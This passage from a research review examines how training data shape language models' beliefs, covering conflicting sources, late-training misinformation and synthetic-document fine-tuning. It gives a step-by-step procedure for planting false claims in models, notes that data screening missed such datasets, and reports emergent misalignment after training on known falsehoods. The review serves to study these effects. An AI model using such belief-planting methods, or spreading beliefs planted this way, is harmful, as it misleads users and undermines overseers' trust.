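where c is the correct solution and w₁ to wₙ are the wrong ones. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. This is the null value, the one expected from a model that only follows frequency. If the model gave the correct solution 59% and each wrong one 4.1%, the share would be 0.59, but pair accuracy would still be 100%.

At 86 million parameters, the share was 59.0% with random errors and 43.5% to 48.8% with a coherent falsehood. The coherent figures are slightly below half largely because the false solutions were a little shorter, which raises their total probability. When both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

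The table gives results by model size. The last two columns come from a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, random errors, second corpus | Share, coherent falsehood, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
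| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for truth at every size. The share of probability on the correct answer shows a modest preference, and in the main corpus only at the largest size. A small model's share can fall below 50% without a preference for errors, because a model that can't do the arithmetic also spreads its probability over wrong answers. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no false solutions, the smallest gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability and the largest 99.7%. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for truth that the share doesn't show.

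He also had the models write out solutions. At 86 million parameters, the models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with a coherent falsehood solved 35.5%. Part of this gap could arise without any preference for truth, because random errors split the remaining probability among different wrong answers, which can leave the correct answer ranked first.

### Unequal frequencies

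When falsehoods were coherent, the models' preference for them closely followed their frequency in the training data. In the smallest models, the false solution got the higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. These percentages exceed the share of false solutions because pair accuracy records only which answer ranks first. A model that gave the false answer 60% probability on every question would rank it first every time.

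A correct minority did better when the errors were random. Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and four different random errors, so a model that only followed frequency would have a share of 20%. At 86 million parameters, the share was 36.1%, averaged over two training runs. The correct answer was still less probable overall, but more probable than its frequency alone would predict.

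### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper claimed that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes more complicated. One experiment replaced the single false rule with up to ten, choosing among them at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 46.6% with one rule to 88.3% with ten. But ten rules produce more different wrong answers than one, so each wrong answer is less probable and more likely to score below the correct one. The share of correct answers from the smallest models fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten.

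The second experiment used one fixed rule that depends on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's probability relative to the one false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. Relative to all the false answers the rule's family could produce, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes. Krestnikov concluded that the first measure rose only because the models became worse at predicting which false answer would appear. He also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that coherent falsehoods make models favor the wrong answer.

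The simplest rule in the second experiment, with a table of one number, is false but consistent, so the share should have been 50%, but it was between 55.6% and 63.0% at all four sizes. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule decide whether models favor the truth over it.

### Whether the model can predict the error

A further experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the program chose among them. For a multiplication problem, the program made the false answer by adding an amount to the correct product. In one version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the amount, a rule that a model can learn. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned. The table gives the share for models with 474 million parameters.

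| How the program chose the false answer | Share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the sum of all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule for all problems of a type | 49.9% |
| No false answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

The second row is the most informative. Its errors follow an exact rule, but the models could not learn it, so the correct answer did as well as it did against random errors. The order of results was similar in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

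The 43.4% does not prove that the models came to prefer the false system. When the correct answer is compared only with the false answer that the rule selects, it still gets 65.1% of the probability. Its share fell below half because the models also gave some probability to other false answers, perhaps because they were less sure of the correct one. Krestnikov's records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the corpora in the table contained different problems.

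A predictable falsehood may also lose its advantage if other text contradicts it. When Krestnikov added steps that check a result with another kind of calculation, pair accuracy under a coherent falsehood rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models. He did not measure the share in this case. Pair accuracy was 60.5% at the largest size, but only two runs tested it.

Regular data may also need to make up a large enough share of the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), small models trained on web text mixed with artificial comparison questions began by answering according to frequency. When these questions made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models never learned the correct procedure and eventually chose answers by their position. At 1%, they went straight from following frequency to solving the task.

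### From mathematics to Wikipedia

Most of Krestnikov's evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can list every possible error. To test ordinary text, he changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs so that half the training paragraphs were false. When he always replaced a given name with the same one, models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, about what we would expect if they followed frequency. The Ballarat experiment also uses one consistent replacement.

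When the replacements were random, the original won in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs. But a typical paragraph had eight changed names, each with many possible replacements, so the usual test is almost useless here. Krestnikov tried to calculate the original name's share of the probability in paragraphs with a single name, but even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave it only 5.6%, because there were about 2,800 alternatives. The Wikipedia test therefore supports the finding that models don't filter out a consistent replacement, but it can't show whether they filter out random ones.

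### Conflicting sources

Pages that disagree about a fact usually differ in other ways too, since one may be a newspaper report and another a forum post. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five biographies gave one set of details in one style and five gave a conflicting set in a different style, so both styles were equally frequent and neither version was true.

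The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version on 63.9% of the test statements, and the well-spelled version a higher probability than the misspelled one on 59.5%. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so it doesn't come from a match in style.

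To find out where such preferences come from, Li, Cao and colleagues attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added biographies that agreed with one group more often than with the other. The model then tended to favor that group's version for the people who had no added biographies. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

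This gives a third way a corpus could settle a contradiction. A model can learn which kinds of source usually agree with the rest of its training text, then give their claims more weight even when the conflicting claims appear equally often. This preference favors true claims only if the rest of the text is mostly accurate.

### Varying relative exposure

Frequency can also affect answers when nothing in the corpus is false. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, although the second condition rules him out. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., but Tong and colleagues suspect that the model's training text links the label more strongly with Clapton.

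They tested this idea on 50 pairs of invented people, each of whom appeared in 40 training sentences. One institution appeared with the first person in 2 sentences and with the second in 2 to 28, depending on the dose. For a second institution, these counts were reversed. The remaining sentences stated neutral facts. They started from the same model each time and trained only its last four layers.

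In the test, the model got short biographies of both people. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the answer depended on other details. The table shows how much the model's preference for the wrong person changed when that institution was the one that training had linked to that person more often. The figures are in nats per token, averaged over three runs.

| Model (about 3 billion parameters) | 2 sentences against 2 | 15 against 2 | 28 against 2 |
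|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

Preference for the wrong name rose with exposure in all nine runs, but by very different amounts. At the highest dose, the wrong name's relative probability rose by a factor of about 1.76 per token in Ministral but only about 1.07 in Llama. The same 14-to-1 imbalance may therefore change one model's answer but not another's.

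Each run started from the same model and kept the total number of sentences constant, so the experiment is good evidence that relative exposure causes the shift. Both people really had the link to the institution, so the experiment does not test true statements against false ones. It also measures a change in preference, which may be too small to change the answer.

### New text against old knowledge

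The corpus can also contradict what a model learned earlier. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They trained matched controls on the same sentences with the true capitals.

When asked directly, the models chose the false capital over the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. Their original training text surely named Paris far more than 1,000 times, so if only the total count mattered, they would have chosen Paris. Text seen later in training seems to have more influence, as it did for the Hubble models that received planted texts late in training. But in other experiments, models did not adopt some planted claims that were too implausible.

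Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models used the false capitals in a game. A simple program is given eight city cards and has to pick the capital of a country. It asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program picked the false capital more often than in the controls, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. With Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the false capital's share of the picks rose from 1.1% to 2.8%.

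The game is lenient because the program can correct one wrong answer in seven. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. The effect is clear, but the rate is far below the model's 100% on the direct questions. The false statements also caused other errors. Google's Gemma 2 picked the true capital 61.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% for its control, and fewer than half of the additional errors were picks of the planted capital.

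Their second experiment used a real misconception about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In New South Wales, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, and police charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries and opinions about the fires. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the misleading posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected ones and 1 of 36 after the neutral text.

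The misleading wording had this effect even when Tian and Rizoiu changed the number in the posts to 24. Models also kept repeating the story of mass arrests after they had stopped repeating the figure of 183. The size of the effect is uncertain, because there were only three runs per condition, and in the runs on misleading posts between 2 and 8 of 12 answers claimed arrests. But a test that asked only for the number would have missed that the story of mass arrests persisted.

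### What is true and what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus to test whether models come to distinguish truth from plausibility as pretraining continues. Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims, labeled as such, like the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

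Accuracy swung up and down from one checkpoint to another, even after trillions of tokens. In a related test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, which can lead a model to continue the sequence and ignore the next sum. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable across the same checkpoints. The swings remained when they measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers, and a single further training step barely changed the results. They believe that simple habits and more general skills compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which prevails. In a small experiment that supports this, continued training on text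 selected to encourage one or the other kept the model to that behavior in the test with sums.

The truth test is designed to mislead, because its prompt examples fit both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true". A checkpoint that fails it may still answer correctly when asked directly whether frogs are reptiles. The swings in test results are therefore better evidence about how a model uses its knowledge than about whether it has it.

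### Agreement on a common misconception

People who get Australia's capital wrong mostly write Sydney. Krestnikov's results suggest that training would not reliably filter out a coherent falsehood like this, one that takes the same form on many pages. If his smallest models are a guide, agreement would depend strongly on the share of pages that are wrong. Two such models, erring independently, would both rank the false answer first on about 52% of questions when 60% of the text is false (0.72 × 0.72), and on about 82% when 80% is false. If the wrong pages named Sydney, Melbourne and Perth equally often, two mistaken models would often name different cities, and models would agree mostly on Canberra.

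Sydney probably also appears near the word "Australia" more often than Canberra does, and the errors Kang and Choi found suggest that this alone could mislead a model.

For many misconceptions, the quality of the sources may matter as much as the number of pages. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tests models on beliefs such as that people are either left-brained or right-brained. If refutations of a myth appear mainly in formal writing, a preference like the one Li, Cao and colleagues found would lead different models to the same correct answer, even if the myth appears just as often. The same preference would also favor a misconception that newspapers repeat.

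Models trained on the same text may still disagree. Tong and colleagues found that the same imbalance affected three models to very different degrees, so one company's model might repeat a misconception that another's rejects. The bushfire posts suggest that models might also agree on part of a misconception, such as the arrests, but give different numbers. If accuracy on misconceptions fluctuates between checkpoints, two models trained on the same pages could agree or disagree depending on when their developers stopped training.

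## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents: repeating a claim or believing it

Tian and Rizoiu's models almost always gave the false capitals when asked directly, but relied on them much less in a game. The training text stated the false capitals without any context. Textbooks, articles and recipes written as if a false claim were true might have a deeper effect, because they would present the claim in many settings, along with reasons for it and consequences of it.

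Synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of such documents for a single claim, all written by another language model. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the method in April 2025 on the company's Alignment Science blog. They intended it for uses in AI safety, such as overwriting dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Their tests suggested that the method can plant all but the most implausible claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues then measured how deeply such claims take hold in *Believe It or Not* (2025).

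### A false baking temperature, step by step

One of their claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The procedure is the same for every claim:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, academic papers and news articles. It then proposes specific documents of each type.
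3. A language model writes the documents, criticizes them and revises them. They average about 500 tokens, and 40,000 of them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.
4. A program puts the same short tag in front of every document and mixes in 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4, the collection that Kandpal and colleagues used for their removal experiment.
5. The researchers train a finished chat model on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. They leave its existing parameters alone and train a much smaller set of added ones. In most experiments, the model was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each copy received one claim.

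The description in the first step settles questions that a bare statement leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Documents that assumed different answers would contradict one another. To see how much consistency matters, Slocum and colleagues took poor documents, with vague or inconsistent statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description, or making them state its content more directly, helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

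The tag and the web pages are meant to keep a model from bringing up the planted subject too often. When thousands of documents concern one subject, a model can reduce its prediction error by steering every text toward that subject. One model was trained on documents about a strongly favorable committee vote for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it suggested a character who reviews the Relyvrio results after her sister dies of ALS. With the tag, a model can learn to raise the subject only after the tag, which ordinary users never type. The training program also leaves the tag out of the prediction error. With both the tag and the web pages, the models brought up the planted subject much less often, though still somewhat more than the original model did.

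### Twenty-four claims, from plausible to absurd

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into the four classes that *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* later used for its larger collection.

| Class | Example of a false claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | 9 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | 5 |
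| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | 5 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | 5 |

The cake claim belongs to the egregious class, as does the claim that the Berlin Wall was a fabrication by Western intelligence services.

The last class provides little evidence about replacing knowledge. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the false versions often seemed more likely, and even the unedited model favored them. The unedited model also declined to answer about half of the direct questions in this class, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model. The scores cover only answered questions.

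They compared SDF with two other ways of planting a claim. For the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 instructions meant to convince a model of the claim, and the researchers placed the most effective one at the start of every conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a program that finds the layer of the network where a fact seems to be stored and changes the parameters there, so that "cake temperature" leads to 450 instead of 350. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect other facts.

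AlphaEdit edits one link between a subject and an object at a time, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single-sentence claims. This caused trouble with some claims, for example that Kansas voters approved an amendment on abortion in 2022 by 52% to 48%. If a sentence said only that "the amendment" passed, the model could not connect it with the others, but if it included the full context, the edit became imprecise. This mismatch between the tool and the task may partly explain AlphaEdit's poor results.

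### Whether the model uses the claim

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. The first part of their test checks whether the model uses the claim when a question doesn't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise a commercial bakery on temperature-related safety rules, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted a world where the claim is true or the real world.

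Models that learned the claim through SDF or instructions usually answered in line with it, except on the egregious claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The judge discarded answers that did not clearly fit either world, so these results cover only the answers that did.

The printed examples show that a planted claim can appear in answers to distantly related questions. One such claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci numbers, an effect supposedly discovered in 2018 by an invented Dr. Elena Marconi. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of university programs that combine psychology and finance, the SDF model attributed the growth of such programs to this effect and estimated $66 million a year. The edited model never mentioned the effect and estimated $23.4 million. The instructed model mentioned it but estimated $23 million. These are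 single answers to a vague question, and the estimates could have differed for unrelated reasons.

The SDF models also gave the false version in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as often as in English, although every synthetic document was in English. This may be compatible with the weak transfer between languages that Gaber and colleagues measured. Even at the 5.9% they found for their larger model, 40,000 English documents would teach as much as about 2,400 in the other language, more than enough to teach an invented fact in their experiments. Llama 3.3 is also much larger than their models and had already learned all of these languages.

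### Whether the claim survives a challenge

A model may use a claim and still drop it as soon as someone objects. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told their models before a question that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. After this warning, the SDF models gave the false version only slightly less often, while the instructed models abandoned it much more often. When asked about the Kansas vote, the instructed model correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

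In a second test, the researchers showed each model a passage that contained the planted claim and asked what was wrong with the passage. The SDF model trained on the Kansas claim looked for the error in a detail about a six-week abortion ban and did not question the result of the vote. In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models usually kept to the claim and often defended it with details from their training documents.

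The egregious claims did worse, and the results were inconsistent across tests. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models full descriptions of both the true and false versions and asked which was more likely, the models rarely chose the false one for egregious claims.

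Making a model reason for longer had almost no effect on how often it gave the false version of a planted claim. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, and made it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on the planted 450°F. It switched between the true and false versions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. They suspect that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning what they take to be true, which could change in later models.

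Contrary evidence changed the SDF models' answers much more than argument did. They gave the false version far less often when a simulated web search returned the description of the real world. However, the original model was about as easy to mislead with a search result that described the false world. The drop is therefore better evidence that models strongly follow a document in front of them than that the SDF models held the claim weakly. In ordinary use, a model with a search tool might correct a planted claim or pick up a false one, regardless of its training text.

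### Whether the claim looks true inside the model

The third part of the test uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a statement is true. The training data were 200 statements that assigned things to categories, some correctly and some not. They then applied the probe to the planted claims and the facts those claims replaced. A claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false.

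Claims taught through SDF mostly passed this probe, apart from the most egregious ones. But so did claims that a model had only been given as instructions, and the model gave those up under pressure. Passing the probe is therefore weak evidence that a model would defend a claim.

A stricter probe gave a different result. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to plant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Because some of the planted claims were true, the probe could not succeed merely by recognizing text from synthetic documents. It picked out most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

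A probe can tell two groups of statements apart for reasons unrelated to truth. When the researchers analyzed what this probe had detected, they found features for false statements, as expected, but also one for hypothetical scenarios and others for things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on this difference. These words also made the planted claims easy to find by talking to a model, which often named the planted claim when asked whether it held any surprising beliefs.

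### How many documents, and how varied

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The false version typically began to appear in answers between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000, the subtle claims and those about earlier events scored high on direct questions, while scores for egregious claims kept rising with more documents. These numbers are well above the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues, perhaps because a claim like the one about cakes has to replace an established answer.

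The number of distinct documents matters less for claims that are plausible to the model. For these claims, the researchers could use substantially fewer distinct documents without a loss, repeating each one more often to keep the amount of training fixed. For an egregious claim about a programming habit, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced how often the model agreed with the claim on direct questions from 80% to 50%.

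Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the same description. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved scores on tasks that depend on the claim indirectly. Tian and Rizoiu trained on short statements of a single kind, which may explain part of the gap they found between direct questions and their game.

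The apparent authority of a source had little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent, and found no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Li, Cao and colleagues found that models preferred newspapers when sources contradicted each other, but synthetic documents all agree, so that preference does not apply to them.

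The best predictor of whether the model would adopt a false claim was the probability it gave that claim before fine-tuning, measured with two-option questions. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

### Larger and better-informed models

Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models adopted them equally well or better, although their greater knowledge might be expected to help them resist false claims. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from a small amount of fine-tuning. Adoption varied somewhat between model families and was highest for the Llama model on which the researchers had developed the method. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the strongest in the comparison, also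 adopted the claims readily. They were trained on synthetic conversations because OpenAI doesn't offer training on plain documents.

The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the Anthropic post about SDF before planting a claim, and put the post in the instructions for another set, but neither method made the models less likely to give the false version. When asked, the original Llama model also rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet it still learned from them. Either it doesn't apply this judgment during training, or the judgment has little influence on what it learns.

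### Pretending and believing

A model that gives the false version everywhere may still only be playing a role, which language models do readily. Fine-tuning might teach it to play a character who thinks that cakes should be baked in a very hot oven. Questions about cakes alone would not distinguish playing this character from believing the claim.

Slocum and colleagues checked their tests by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a false description was true. It scored well on open questions and on two-option questions, so high scores on those tests don't rule out pretending. When they also told the model to scrutinize its answers, its scores fell, while the SDF models' scores stayed high. In situations they constructed so that acting on the claim would hurt someone, the pretending model gave the false version much less often than the SDF models on the subtle claims and on those about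 events before the end of its training data.

This second test relies on a model dropping a role when someone could get hurt. Developers train models to avoid harm, but the training isn't perfect, so a model may stay in a role anyway. The test also can't rule out a role that fine-tuning has made permanent, though it is unclear what would separate such a role from a belief.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the problem isn't specific to SDF. Researchers have to check whether the fine-tuning worked with the same uncertain methods they would use to test whether any model holds a belief. Planted beliefs might still be role-play or change with the context. The paper argues that this probably depends mostly on the content of a belief and much less on how the model acquired it. The results of Slocum and colleagues fit this view, since the claims on which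 models behaved inconsistently were the egregious ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "belief" in two ways. If a belief is a pattern of behavior, a model can hold it more or less deeply, and the model trained on the false law of gravity believed that law when solving problems but not when criticizing texts. If a belief is a single stored verdict that the model consults every time, that model has no clear belief about gravity. Researchers studying agreement between models don't need to choose between these definitions, but they do need to report which kind of question they asked, because the same model can give the synthetic documents' answer to one kind and the real-world answer to another.

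### One model for any claim

SDF requires a new training run for each set of claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to avoid this by training a single model on documents about thousands of claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt before each document. The researchers could then replace it with a claim the model had not been trained on and test whether the model treated that claim as its own knowledge. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

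An answer counted only if the model acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. The original model often went along with a claim in its prompt but nearly always named the prompt as the source, so it scored 0.09 on simple questions. Training on documents covering 100 claims raised the score to 0.65, and training on documents covering 10,000 claims raised it to 0.86. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably raised the scores. Scores were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

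For comparison, the researchers used ordinary SDF to train 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about one claim. The prompted model came close to these when reasoning about a claim's consequences or making estimates that depended on it. It did worse when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Slocum and colleagues had found a similar difference between SDF and instructions.

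The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt. Its scores improved on some tests, but the researchers acknowledge that these scores are harder to trust because they had trained the model on the behavior the tests measure. They therefore also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they appeared no more for a false claim than for a true fact.

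These models passed several tests of belief depth on a claim without having trained on any document about it. They had learned a general way of treating a given statement as background knowledge. A high score on such tests therefore doesn't show that a model learned the claim from many documents.

### How far a claim spreads

Slocum and colleagues found that a planted fact affected tasks where it was relevant. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* examines whether synthetic documents also change a model's attitudes, using documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of illness. After training, the models' sentiment shifted on questions directly about these subjects but not on loosely related questions, and their behavior on practical tasks stayed the same.

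The same researchers also fine-tuned models on conversations in which people expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect weakened as questions moved further from the conversations' topics, but it still appeared in a practical task that tested for gender bias. They conclude that stated preferences carry over into actions more readily than facts planted through documents.

This doesn't contradict the finding about smart ovens. Code for an oven needs a temperature, and a model trained on the cake documents supplies 450°F. A fact about factory farming doesn't by itself tell a model what to do, so the model can learn it and behave as before. But documents can still influence later learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, after pretraining, on synthetic documents that discuss a specification, the text in which a developer sets out how a model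 should behave. They then gave the models identical fine-tuning on good behavior. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification their documents discussed.

### Damage from training against what a model knows

Fine-tuning a model on one claim can affect its judgments about unrelated things. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the researchers asked models whether entities were real or fictional. The fictional ones included well-known examples such as Hogwarts and names the researchers had invented. The models trained on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell these apart from real entities, while the model trained on claims in the prompt kept most of it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed in either case, so those tests would not have revealed the loss.

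*Knowingly Wrong* reports a more worrying effect. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* tests whether false but harmless text can do the same.

The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions on arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five groups by how wrong they were and fine-tuned a copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each group. In arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more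 misaligned the copy trained on them was. But nonsensical answers also differ from slightly wrong ones in other ways, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that disbelief is the cause.

A second experiment came closer to SDF. The researchers took 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true version, and produced two kinds of false training data for each. For one kind, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave a model a description of a world where that outcome had happened, including its consequences. They removed the instructions and descriptions before training, so the model was fine-tuned only on the resulting conversations.

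Every fine-tuned model gave the false version when asked. The researchers then used a probe to measure how far each model still rated the true version above the false one. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, those that still favored the true version most strongly tended to be the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding a claim about Pluto that didn't fit the pattern, and 0.77 on another. Training on the described worlds caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and most of the models trained this way rated the false version higher.

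The researchers attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. Their results support this, but they tested only 12 events and couldn't change the conflict while keeping the text the same, so they can't rule out other explanations. When two models had kept the true version equally strongly, the one trained on a described world still tended to be less misaligned. So something else about the two kinds of text must matter too, perhaps the evasive tone of answers from a model ordered not to admit the truth.

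Screening the data would not have given warning. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the conversations in any of the false datasets, and a language model asked to look for harm flagged at most 1.2%. The same two checks flagged 76% to 99% of the examples in datasets with openly harmful medical or financial advice. A third method, which compares the data with activation patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty, did respond to the false datasets, but equally to both kinds.

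If the researchers' explanation is right, a highly implausible claim is harder to plant with SDF, and a model that repeats it without believing it is more likely to behave badly elsewhere. Synthetic documents should carry less of this risk than instructing a model to assert a falsehood, because they describe a world in which the claim is true.

The first experiment also complicates comparisons between models. After training on wrong answers, the models wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject. But when the researchers measured probabilities in multiple-choice questions, they still favored the correct option. Two models trained this way to say Ballarat could agree on Canberra in a multiple-choice test and on Ballarat in conversation.

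## Documents that say a claim is false, fictional or unreliable

The synthetic documents in the previous section all presented their claim as true. In ordinary text, many false claims are mentioned mostly by people who reject them. A fact-checker who writes that Sydney is not the capital of Australia mentions the claim without asserting it, but still puts "Sydney" and "capital of Australia" in one sentence, just as a careless travel writer who asserts the claim does.

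Documents that call a claim false make it harder to define the corpus version of a fact. Suppose 1,000 pages mention the claim that Ballarat is the capital, and 950 of them call it a hoax. A program that searches for names that occur together, as Kang and Choi's did, counts all 1,000 pages for Ballarat. A reader counts 50 for it and 950 against. The reader's count is the better guide, so the corpus version is what a careful reader would conclude from the text, including its labels, denials and corrections. A model trained on these pages that answers Ballarat has departed from its corpus, even though 1,000 pages mention that answer.

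### Labels around a false document

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model learns less from documents it could recognize as false. They began every synthetic document with a sentence stating that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. In another version, they also summarized the false description and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both disclaimers weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous line, which presented each document as a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily found the disclaimer and recognized the contents as false.

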